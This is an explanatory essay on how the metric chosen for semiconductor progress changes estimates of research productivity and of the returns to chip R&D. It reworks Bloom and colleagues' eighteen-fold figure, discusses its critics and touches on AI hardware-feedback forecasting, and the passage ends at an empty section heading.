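# How the choice of output metric for semiconductor progress changes estimated returns to research

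## What are the measures of chip progress, and why would the choice between them matter?

Economists judge how productive semiconductor research is by comparing how fast chips improve with how much research effort goes into improving them. They can estimate the effort from company research budgets. Improvement is harder to measure because chips have become denser, cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient at different rates, so estimates of research productivity depend on which measure is used. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which gives the best-known estimate, uses the number of transistors on a chip and finds that research productivity has fallen eighteen-fold since 1971. AI forecasters have since used the same method to guess whether AI systems that do chip research could speed up the growth of their own computing power.

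### Chips and the firms behind them

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip computes by turning billions of them on and off. Factories build transistors on a wafer, a round disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. An AI chip is sold as a package containing one or more logic dies, with stacks of memory mounted beside them. Some dies are defective, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield tends to fall as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

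A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name like "5 nanometre". The industry began naming nodes after the transistor's shrinking features in the early 1990s, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. The names are now closer to brands than to measurements. The chip used as an example below is made on a process called 4N, which analysts price as part of the 5 nanometre family.

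Separate firms share the work of making such a chip. A designer, such as NVIDIA, decides what circuits the chip contains and sells the finished product. A foundry, such as the Taiwanese company TSMC, manufactures the wafers to the designer's plans. Toolmakers supply the foundry's machines. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, builds the lithography equipment that uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. All of these firms do research, but designers mostly find ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor, while foundries and toolmakers mostly find ways to make transistors smaller or cheaper.

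### Five metrics, worked out for one chip

NVIDIA's H100, an AI processor, is a convenient example because its specifications are public and outside analysts have estimated much of the rest. It has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm² (NVIDIA, 2022).

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 98 million per square millimetre. A designer can raise the transistor count without raising density by using a bigger die.

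Cost per transistor is the cost of making a working chip divided by the number of transistors on it, and it has to be estimated. The research group Epoch AI, in the *Methodology* for its data on chip components, estimates that a 5 nanometre wafer costs about $17,500. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of the H100's size. If 60 percent of them work, which is Epoch AI's central assumption for similarly sized dies in a later NVIDIA chip, each good die costs about $490, or $6 per billion transistors. That excludes memory and packaging. The H200, which has the same die with more memory, costs $3,480 to produce by Epoch AI's estimate, or about $44 per billion transistors. A buyer who pays $26,000 for an H100 pays $325 per billion. All three figures are "dollars per transistor", and the largest is more than fifty times the smallest. Mack's account of falling transistor costs uses something like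 the first, the cost of the finished silicon.

Chip performance is how fast a chip does a stated task, whatever its price. The usual unit for AI chips is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, which depends heavily on the number format. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 with 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed when a neural network contains zeros in the right pattern. Without sparsity, the peak is about 989 trillion. Using 8-bit numbers doubles either figure. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, outside the units specialised for multiplying matrices, runs at 67 trillion. Gains on real jobs can also differ from gains in peak speed. The H100's 16-bit peak is about 3.2 times that of its predecessor, the A100, but NVIDIA projected gains of up to 4 times in training one large language model and up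 to 30 times in running another, partly because the newer systems had faster networking.

FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, is a chip's computing speed divided by its price. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. At 16 bits, and without adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought 33 billion FLOP/s in 2023 and 38 billion in 2025, although the chip itself had not changed. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the width of the numbers it handles, so that a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not by itself count as progress.

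FLOP/s per watt is a chip's speed divided by its power draw. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, which gives 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Since a watt is one joule per second, this is also the number of operations the chip performs per joule.

| Metric | Unit | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | transistors per mm² | 98 million |
| Cost per transistor | dollars per billion transistors | about $6 (logic die only) |
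| Chip performance | speed at a stated task | 989 trillion FLOP/s (peak, 16-bit, no sparsity) |
| FLOP per dollar | FLOP/s per dollar of chip price | 38 billion (16-bit, 2025 price) |
| FLOP per watt | FLOP/s per watt | 1.4 trillion (16-bit) |

### How the metrics are linked

Two identities tie most of this together:

FLOP per dollar = transistors per dollar × FLOP/s per transistor

FLOP per watt = FLOP/s per transistor ÷ watts per transistor

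At the H100's 2025 price, a dollar buys about 3.1 million transistors. Each transistor contributes about 12,400 FLOP/s, so a dollar buys about 38 billion FLOP/s. Each transistor also accounts for about 9 billionths of a watt, so the chip performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt.

Density enters one step before either line, because the number of transistors a dollar buys is density divided by the price of a square millimetre of chip. If a new node doubles both density and the cost of processing each square millimetre, the cost per transistor does not change.

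The second factor in the first identity, FLOP/s per transistor, can change a lot by itself. In its preliminary accounting, NVIDIA attributed the H100's roughly six-fold gain in peak speed over the A100 to 22 percent more processing blocks, a doubling of the work each block does per clock tick, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and a further doubling from switching to 8-bit numbers. The last doubling comes from a change in arithmetic, so a transistor-density series would not capture it.

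Chip buyers also may not benefit when transistors get cheaper. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that logic makes up less than 15 percent of the production cost of the B200, the H100's successor, and that NVIDIA keeps a gross margin of about 80 percent on the chip. Halving the cost of its logic transistors would therefore cut the production cost by less than 8 percent. If NVIDIA kept the price the same, FLOP per dollar would not change.

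The choice between measures used to matter much less, because shrinking transistors improved density, speed and energy efficiency together. For decades chips followed a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, under which a transistor became faster and used less power as it shrank. Mack dates the breakdown of this rule to the early 2000s, when transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep cutting the voltage. After that, smaller transistors were still usually cheaper, but they were no longer automatically faster or more efficient.

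### What Moore claimed, and what "Moore's law" came to mean

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted both the number of components on a chip and the cost of each. Components included resistors and diodes as well as transistors. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each. Past a certain point, the extra complexity ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year, and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

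Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the growth in components per chip by source. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times as densely. Together these gave a 640-fold increase, whereas annual doubling over the period amounts to about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. On these figures, density rose about 3,200-fold while the component count rose 64,000-fold. Moore thought the cleverness was nearly used up, with at most another factor of four to come, and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

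Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, found two problems with the 1975 version. Moore had changed the quantity he was measuring without saying so, from the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component to the largest number on any chip. And his last data point, a chip that stored 16,384 bits, appeared on his own graph at around 32,000 components, when the calculation needed 64,000. The factor of 100 is a residual, so any error in the total carries over into it.

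The meaning of Moore's law kept changing. In Tuomi's account, the law in the 1980s was that transistors per chip doubled every 18 months. By the early 1990s it referred to microprocessor power, and later in that decade to computing power at a fixed cost. Mollick (2006) argues that the law looked accurate for so long because people kept revising it as the industry changed. In the early 1980s, for instance, it was commonly a rule about memory chips. Intel's *Press Kit* now describes it as a doubling of transistors every two years with minimal rise in cost, which loosely restores cost to the definition. The doubling period makes a large difference over ten years. Doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, every 18 months by about 100, and every two years by 32.

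Bloom and colleagues note that performance per watt or the cost of information technology "could also be considered", and they choose transistor count as the original and most famous version of Moore's Law. It is the most famous version, but the original used the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest.

### From a metric to an estimate of research productivity

Research productivity is the proportional growth rate of the chosen metric divided by research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. A firm that spends $1 billion when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 10,000 effective researchers, even if part of the money went on equipment. Without this adjustment, rising wages would make research productivity seem to fall even if a fixed number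 of people kept producing the same percentage gain every year.

The relation between effort and progress is called the idea production function. A common form, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes from the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the output metric, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. If the exponent λ (lambda) is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because some of them work on the same ideas. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because dividing research spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid recruits. They also try 3/4 as a check.

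The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns. With λ at 1, research productivity is α × A^(−β), so it falls by a factor of 2^β each time the metric doubles. That means it halves if β is 1 and drops by 13 percent if β is 0.2. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth indefinitely. Many growth models assume this, and Bloom and colleagues set out to test it.

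The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times the metric doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When λ is 1, the equation implies that A^β is approximately proportional to the total research done so far, once the starting level is negligible, so doubling that total multiplies A by about 2^(1/β).

Steady growth gives a shortcut. Suppose the metric grows at a constant rate g_A and effort at a constant rate g_S. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. But S^λ is growing at λ × g_S while A^(−β) is shrinking at β × g_A, and they can only cancel if the two rates are equal. Hence

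r = λ/β = g_A/g_S

Two growth rates are enough to estimate r, but not to estimate λ and β separately. The shortcut also assumes steady growth, so the ratio can be far off for years when budgets have just jumped or progress has just slowed.

If research effort doubles every ten years, a metric that doubles every two years gives an r of 5, and one that doubles every five years gives an r of 2, even though the research is the same.

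In hardware feedback, AI does the chip research, the better chips supply more computing power, and that power runs more AI. Each round of this loop comes faster than the last if r is high enough. The threshold is 1 in the simple model used in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025).

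## How was the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity calculated?

Bloom and colleagues estimated research productivity for chips from a growth rate for their output metric and a series for research effort, both covering 1971 to 2014. They assumed the growth rate and built the research series from company accounts and patents.

### Output: 35 percent in every year

Bloom and colleagues measure semiconductor progress by the number of transistors on a computer's central processor chip. Their evidence is a Wikipedia graph that plots transistor counts by year on a logarithmic scale. The points lie near a straight line, which on such a scale means constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues take the slope to be a doubling every two years, or 35 percent a year.

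That 35 percent is the continuous growth rate that gives a doubling every two years (ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35). If growth is compounded once a year, the same doubling requires 41 percent a year, because 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2. The blog Nintil, in a re-examination of the chip data, compounds the 35 percent annually from 1995 to 2015 and gets a 404-fold increase in transistors, whereas ten doublings give a 1,024-fold increase.

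Bloom and colleagues used a single growth rate for chips, rather than measuring growth year by year, because they wanted to explain nearly half a century of steady growth. They mention that they could have used averages for each decade, and for crops they did something similar, measuring yield growth over successive five-year periods. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a short summary for general readers, shows output growth for chips as a horizontal line at 35 percent and research effort as a rising curve. Because output growth is constant, research productivity falls by the same factor that research effort rises.

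The working paper's abstract refers to doubling "the density of computer chips", but the data are counts of transistors per chip. The version that Bloom and colleagues published in the American Economic Review in April 2020 keeps the 18-fold figure, and its abstract still refers to chip density. By Moore's own 1975 figures, the count had grown about 20 times as much as density since 1959, because chips had become larger. The 35 percent therefore includes any growth that came from bigger chips, and a reader who takes the abstract literally will apply the estimate to the wrong quantity.

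### Input: the research of 41 firms

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues collected data on R&D spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers worldwide. Most of the figures come from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. The list includes firms that mattered more in 1971 than they do now, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

Conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung make many things besides chips, and their accounts do not show how much of their R&D spending went on semiconductors. The authors estimated the share from patents. If a fifth of a company's US patents fell in the class for semiconductor devices, they counted about a fifth of its R&D spending. They then divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which they used as the wage, to get an effective number of researchers.

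That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the rest is arithmetic:

growth of research effort = ln 18 ÷ 43 years ≈ 6.8% a year (before rounding the 18)

β = 6.8 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.2

r = 35 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 5

Research productivity fell by the same 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth, or 630 percent a year, and transistor counts would have doubled every 40 days.

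Chips went through more than 21 doublings during the 18-fold fall, so each doubling needed only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

This is why chips have a low β even though their research productivity fell quickly. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the US economy fell more slowly, by 5.3 percent a year, but they put β at 3.4. The economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year, so a similar decline in research productivity came with far less progress than in chips. Among the cases for which they estimate β, only one version of the cotton calculation, in which research productivity rose, gives a lower β than chips. They suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to justify growing research budgets despite falling returns.

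In their check with λ at 3/4, research productivity falls by 5.1 percent a year, or about nine-fold over the period. The returns to research are still 5, because β drops to about 0.15 and 0.75 ÷ 0.15 = 5.

### What happens when different research is counted

The authors repeated the calculation with several definitions of relevant research. The last column below gives the implied r, which is 35 percent divided by each rate of decline.

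| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Rate of decline per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

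The rows of the table vary the input but all use the same output, growth of 35 percent a year, so they cannot show how much the result depends on choosing transistor count as the output metric.

The narrow measure scales every firm's R&D by the semiconductor share of its patents, which makes a large difference for Intel, whose share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. The broad measure counts all the R&D of semiconductor firms like Intel and uses patents only to scale down the R&D of conglomerates. By elimination, the baseline is the broad measure with conglomerates at full weight. The half-weight rows discount conglomerates and also newer firms that specialise in memory or in chips for cars and televisions. Discounting all these firms makes research effort rise more steeply, so they must have done a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014.

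The two Intel rows are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the research in the baseline series, so the 347-fold rise mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. Bloom and colleagues noted in a January 2017 draft that Intel and AMD processors appear most often on the Moore's law graph, which is a reason to look at those firms. But the early Intel could build on what older firms had learned, and the two rows leave out those older firms' research.

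That January draft also shows how much the headline figure depends on old company records. It used the same 35 percent for output but reported a 78-fold fall in research productivity, with alternative estimates from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. It left out AT&T, IBM, Toshiba and other large companies because the authors could not yet separate their chip research from the rest of their R&D. By September, the authors had patent data they could use to estimate the chip research. Intel's share of the 1971 total dropped from 2.7 percent to 0.4 percent, which implies that the revision raised that year's total roughly seven-fold. The estimated fall in research productivity shrank from 78-fold to 18-fold, and the implied r rose from about 3.5 to about 5.

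Nintil also questions the list of firms. In recent years Intel spent far more on R&D than any other firm in the data, and some of the others, such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, may never have had a chip on the Moore's law graph. Nintil therefore tried leaving out every firm that designs chips and counting only TSMC and the toolmakers. Their combined R&D spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. The skilled wage nearly doubled over the same period, so their research effort, which is spending divided by that wage, rose about eight-fold.

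Nintil compares this with the eight-fold rise in the narrow measure and concludes that the original result stands. Research productivity did fall on this definition too, but the research effort of TSMC and its suppliers rose eight-fold in 20 years, while the narrow measure took 43 years to rise as much. Their effort grew by about 10.5 percent a year, which implies an r of 3.3 if transistor counts kept growing at 35 percent. TSMC was also a young company in 1995, so this estimate has some of the same weakness as the Intel rows.

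### The authors' caveats, and two objections

Bloom and colleagues say their biggest worry on the input side would be missing research from the early years, which would exaggerate the rise in effort. The change from 78 to 18 suggests they were right to worry. If they have still missed some early research, the true fall is smaller than 18-fold and r is higher than 5.

Bloom et al. are less concerned about chipmakers' use of discoveries from other fields, such as materials science. Such outside help makes chip research look more productive than it is, so it could explain a fall only if chipmakers had received more of it in the 1970s than later. Bloom et al. know of no evidence that they did.

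The wage adjustment may also overstate the growth of research effort. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, in which case the cost of a researcher of constant ability would have risen faster than the average graduate's pay. The authors report similar results when they replace the wage with GDP per person. Nintil adds that the authors apply American wages to firms in Taiwan and Europe.

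"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges the talk of Moore's law slowing down and argues that any slowdown "would only reinforce the finding". The arithmetic supports this, since research productivity would have fallen 36-fold instead of 18-fold if growth in transistor counts had halved to 17.5 percent a year by 2014. But if growth was slower than 35 percent in the early 1970s and sped up later, the true fall was less than 18-fold.

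Chip firms also do research for reasons other than fitting more transistors on a chip, such as reducing power use. The calculation counts this spending as transistor research, so it overstates the fall in productivity if the share spent on other goals has grown. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts the point but doubts that it could account for the result. Research would be as productive as it was in the early 1970s only if the share aimed at transistor counts had fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent.

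The semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell by a factor of nine, which makes such a shift more plausible. But the narrow measure already adjusts for changes in this share at every firm and still shows an eight-fold rise in research effort. For productivity to have stayed constant, seven-eighths of the remaining semiconductor research would also have to have moved to other goals. Clancy's conclusion seems right, although patent shares are a rough guide to what researchers were working on.

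Another objection is that percentage growth is the wrong measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s and had become some 32 million times as dense. On this view, it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as a doubling did at the start. In absolute terms, at 35 percent growth a year, the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold. Each effective researcher was therefore adding about 165,000 times as many transistors.

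Bloom and colleagues largely concede this. They define an idea as something that raises the metric by a given percentage, and they say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages because the growth models they test do so. Percentages also suit the question of hardware feedback, which depends on whether each doubling of computing power arrives sooner than the last. The objection is mainly to the word "harder" and does not affect β or r.

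### A challenge from patent data

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the more fundamental criticism that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas. They observe research effort and growth, treat growth as a count of new ideas, and choose a β for each sector that closes the gap between effort and growth, so the equation always fits. But growth per researcher could also fall because of regulation or changes in competition, even if researchers were having as many ideas as ever.

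To separate these possibilities, Fort and colleagues count patents as ideas. They matched US patents to census records of all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Across all these firms, R&D roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which is the pattern Bloom and colleagues describe. They then look separately at how well research produces patents and how well patents produce growth.

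They find that research has not become worse at producing patents. Across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. Extra research also seems to yield more than it used to. At the start of the period, a firm that raised its R&D by 10 percent tended to get about 2.6 percent more patents, and by 2016 about 4.8 percent more. These are correlations within firms over time, which they do not claim are causal. They also checked whether firms were getting fewer patents over time for reasons unrelated to their research spending, and found a clear decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test.

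The link between patents and growth has also persisted. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years. The growth that patents did not account for declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now be gaining less from other firms' ideas, which would be a kind of diminishing return that cannot be seen in a firm's own patents.

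This evidence seriously challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find across the economy, though it is much less relevant to the estimate for chips. Regulation and weak competition can hold down a company's sales, but Bloom and colleagues measure chip progress by counting transistors. They also assume that the count kept growing at a constant rate, so their chip calculation contains no slowdown for these factors to explain.

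The two studies also cover different firms. Fort and colleagues study American companies in every industry, so their data do not cover all the research at TSMC, Samsung or ASML. In their data, manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent to 12 percent, while firms in information, management and professional services came to hold most of them. The average for American firms could therefore rise even if it fell in semiconductors. Among listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues mostly relied on, Fort and colleagues find that patents per R&D dollar fell, but that measures adjusted for patent quality rose.

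They also acknowledge that patents cover only some of firms' ideas, and that the unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be getting scarcer.

If chip firms still get as many patents from each effective researcher as they did in 1971, doubling the transistor count now takes 18 times as many patents, because it takes 18 times as many effective researchers. One could then say that each idea contributes less, even though ideas are as easy to find as ever. This interpretation would not change the amount of research needed for a doubling, so r would still be about 5.

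## What does changing the metric do to the arithmetic?

The estimate that r is about 5 depends on transistor counts growing by 35 percent a year. To use a different output metric, one can keep the same research series and recalculate with another growth rate. This often leaves the fall in research productivity unchanged, but it can change r and β a lot.

### Any steady metric gives an 18-fold fall

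Comparing research productivity at the start of a period with its level at the end gives

fall in research productivity = rise in effort × (growth rate at the start ÷ growth rate at the end)

If the metric grows at a constant rate, the bracket equals 1 and the fall equals the rise in research effort, whatever the rate is. A metric that grew by 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014 shows an 18-fold fall, and so does one that grew by 2 percent a year. The 18-fold figure therefore measures how much research effort grew, not how fast chips improved.

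If growth slows, the bracket is larger than 1 and research productivity falls by a larger factor than effort rises. Bloom and colleagues found this for the whole US economy, where they measured progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from slower TFP growth. A semiconductor metric whose growth sped up would show a fall smaller than 18-fold, but its growth rate would have to rise 18-fold to show no fall at all.

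### r and β depend on how fast the metric grows

Suppose a second metric M is a power of the first, so that M = A^k. M then grows k times as fast as A in percentage terms. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of M = kα × S^λ × M^(−β/k)

This has the same form as before, with λ unchanged, so the new parameters are

β_M = β/k and r_M = k × r

For example, the number of transistors in a square millimetre is roughly the square of the number that fit along a one-millimetre line. If transistor density grows by 35 percent a year, the number along the line grows by 17.5 percent, so k is ½. For the same chips and the same research, switching from density to the number along the line halves r from 5.1 to 2.6 and doubles β from 0.19 to 0.39.

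If two metrics each grow at a constant rate, the first equals a constant times the second raised to the power k, where k is the first metric's growth rate divided by the second's. When λ is 1, β times a metric's growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort, 6.8 percent, so a slower-growing metric has a higher β.

Rescaling can also move r across 1, the threshold for accelerating hardware feedback in the simple model. That threshold only applies if doubling the metric doubles the research effort the hardware supplies. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its software estimates, because some of them measure how efficiently a program learns from data rather than how much compute it needs to run.

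### Three invented metrics

The table compares three made-up metrics over the same 43 years. In each case, research effort grows by 6.8 percent a year, or 18-fold over the whole period. The growth ratio is the metric's growth rate divided by that 6.8 percent.

| Invented metric | Growth at start | Growth at end | Fall in research productivity | Growth ratio at start | Growth ratio at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
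| Steady 35% | 35% | 35% | 18-fold | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Steady 10% | 10% | 10% | 18-fold | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Slowing | 50% | 5% | 180-fold | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Research productivity falls 18-fold under both steady metrics, but each doubling of the 35 percent metric takes about 14 percent more researchers than the last, while each doubling of the 10 percent metric takes about 60 percent more. The 18-fold fall alone is therefore not enough to work out how many more researchers each doubling takes.

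The fall in research productivity is ten times as large with the slowing metric, because its growth rate drops to a tenth of what it was. This metric also starts with the highest growth ratio of the three and ends with the lowest. A change of metric can therefore alter the measured fall in research productivity without altering r, or alter r without altering the fall.

### Why β is hard to compare across industries

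*Estimating Idea Production*, a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of ways to estimate these parameters, reports that Bloom and colleagues' β is 0.2 for chips, far below their β for the US economy (3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published version).

Returns to research diminish much less per doubling of transistor counts than per doubling of TFP, but the two doublings are hardly comparable. If TFP doubled, the whole economy would produce twice as much from the same labour and capital. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while TFP grew far less.

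Under the scaling rule, β depends heavily on the units. Suppose doubling the transistor count made a chip only 4 percent more useful. If we measured chips by usefulness, it would grow by about 2 percent a year, and the β for chips would be about 3, like the economy's. The 4 percent is invented, but we need some conversion of this kind before we can compare a β for transistors with a β for anything else.

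Bloom and colleagues do not report β for their medical cases because "units would matter" there, but units also matter in the cases they do report. Their summary table lists a β of 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields (depending on the version of the calculation) and 1.1 for company sales. Differences in research difficulty probably explain some of the gap, since it may well be harder to improve a corn plant than a chip. But the estimates of β don't separate the effect of research difficulty from that of the choice of units.

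The yearly decline in research productivity does not have this problem when growth is steady, because k cancels out. But it mostly reflects how fast research budgets grew, so it does not measure difficulty either.

### Should progress be counted in percentages or in transistors?

So far an idea has meant something that raises the metric by a given percentage. One could instead count the transistors that each researcher adds. With λ at 1, multiplying the idea production function by A and dividing by S gives

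transistors added per researcher each year = α × A^(1−β)

The number of transistors each researcher adds per year rises as chips improve if β is below 1, stays the same if β is exactly 1, and falls if β is above 1. With β at 0.2, it grows as the 0.8th power of the transistor count. That is why the 18-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher is also a 165,000-fold rise in transistors added per researcher.

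Changing the definition does not reverse the result for the economy, because its β is about 3. At 1.5 percent a year, TFP roughly tripled over the seven decades in which research productivity fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell about 14-fold. The objection that exponential growth is the wrong baseline is much stronger for chips than for the economy.

The economist Brad DeLong raised that objection in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. In a later comment, *Should-Read* (2017), he accepts that ideas are getting harder to find "in the level-log specification", which relates the level of research effort to percentage growth, but asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues call their choice "just a convenient definition". They add that it fits patent statistics for most of the twentieth century, when a roughly constant flow of patents accompanied steady percentage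 growth.

Percentages also make practical sense for chips because a better manufacturing process shrinks every transistor. A process that makes room for 10 percent more transistors adds a few hundred to an early processor and billions to a current one, though the improvement is the same. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold in 43 years, but would have risen only about 16-fold if the industry had kept adding the same number each year as it did at the start.

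Absolute counts are also much more sensitive to units. If density grew by 35 percent a year, each researcher's yearly contribution would rise 165,000-fold when counted per square millimetre, but only about 96-fold when counted along a one-millimetre line. Measured as percentage growth, it would fall 18-fold in both cases.

Recent work suggests that percentages may be the wrong default for measuring growth in the economy as a whole. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts across countries and periods, though the size of the increase occasionally changes, as it did around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that US data favour this model over the exponential one even when the analysis starts by assuming that the additive model is unlikely. On this view, a falling percentage growth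 rate does not mean that an economy has become less innovative. Research productivity still falls, however, because the number of researchers behind each increase has grown so much.

Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the version of a metric that would eventually grow exponentially if research inputs did. For example, programmers rate chess programs in Elo points, and for the open-source program Stockfish, a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling the computing power. If Stockfish gains 99 points every year, its efficiency doubles every year, but its Elo rating grows by a smaller percentage each time. The rule would therefore favour efficiency. However, the rule assumes that the idea production function is right, so a metric chosen this way cannot be used to test that function.

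Fort and colleagues use yet another definition of an idea by counting patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay about their study, gives the example of researchers who breed better seeds that farmers do not buy. Crop yields would stay flat even though the research had succeeded. Likewise, a patent on a new transistor design counts as an idea even if no foundry uses the design, but an unused design adds nothing to the transistor count. Patents are therefore better than the transistor count for measuring whether researchers are still inventing things, but worse for measuring what reaches the chip.

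### When the growth ratio is not r

Outside steady growth, dividing the metric's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort can give a badly wrong estimate of r. Suppose a field keeps the same number of researchers for ten years, and they continue to make discoveries. The metric improves but effort does not grow, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true value of r.

Erdil and colleagues found a less extreme version of this with Stockfish. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, while research effort, which they measured by the number of tests its developers ran, grew by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the idea production function to the detailed history, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates therefore overestimated r by a factor of almost three and put it above 1 instead of below it,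 though the standard error is large enough that the true value could also be above 1.

A field can also take a long time to settle into steady growth. If effort grows by 6.8 percent a year and λ is 1, the idea production function implies that a disturbance to the metric's growth rate takes about ten years to fade by half. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 20 years. (Strictly, these are half-lives of the gap between the reciprocal of the growth rate and its steady-state value.)

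The function also leaves out the delay between doing research and selling the resulting chip. In steady growth the delay does not affect the ratio, because past effort grew at the same rate as current effort, but it does matter after a change in budgets. Suppose chips take ten years to benefit from research, and five years ago effort began growing by 14 percent a year instead of 6.8. The metric would still be growing by 35 percent a year, so the ratio would be 2.5, although r was still 5.1. A recent boom in research spending can therefore make r look too low, and a recent cut can make it look too high.

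Smooth growth also makes λ hard to estimate, because the data then determine only the ratio λ/β. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and TFP in the US data, so for separating λ from β, 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. They estimated β at 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5. Their estimate of r was much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only after they ruled out negative values of λ.

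They also could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research had no effect on growth. λ is even harder to estimate from the chip calculation, because Bloom and colleagues assumed that chips improved at a constant 35 percent a year. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits that assumption, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. Setting both to zero also fits, in which case chips would have improved at the same rate however many people worked on them. That last case is hard to believe given what we know about how chips get made, but the two series don't rule it out.

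*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, deals with the problem by starting from r. For software, it takes an r of 1.25 from earlier estimates, assumes a λ of 0.4, and calculates the parameter for diminishing returns as 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32. With a λ of 1, the same r would have given 0.8.

The value of λ matters most when research effort jumps. If effort rose tenfold overnight, the metric's growth rate would rise tenfold with λ at 1, but only about 2.5-fold with λ at 0.4. Bloom and colleagues suspect that λ is lower in the short run than over decades, because a field that doubles in a year will duplicate more work and run short of talented people. Estimates from decades of gradual growth may therefore overstate the effect of a sudden increase.

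### Average r and current r

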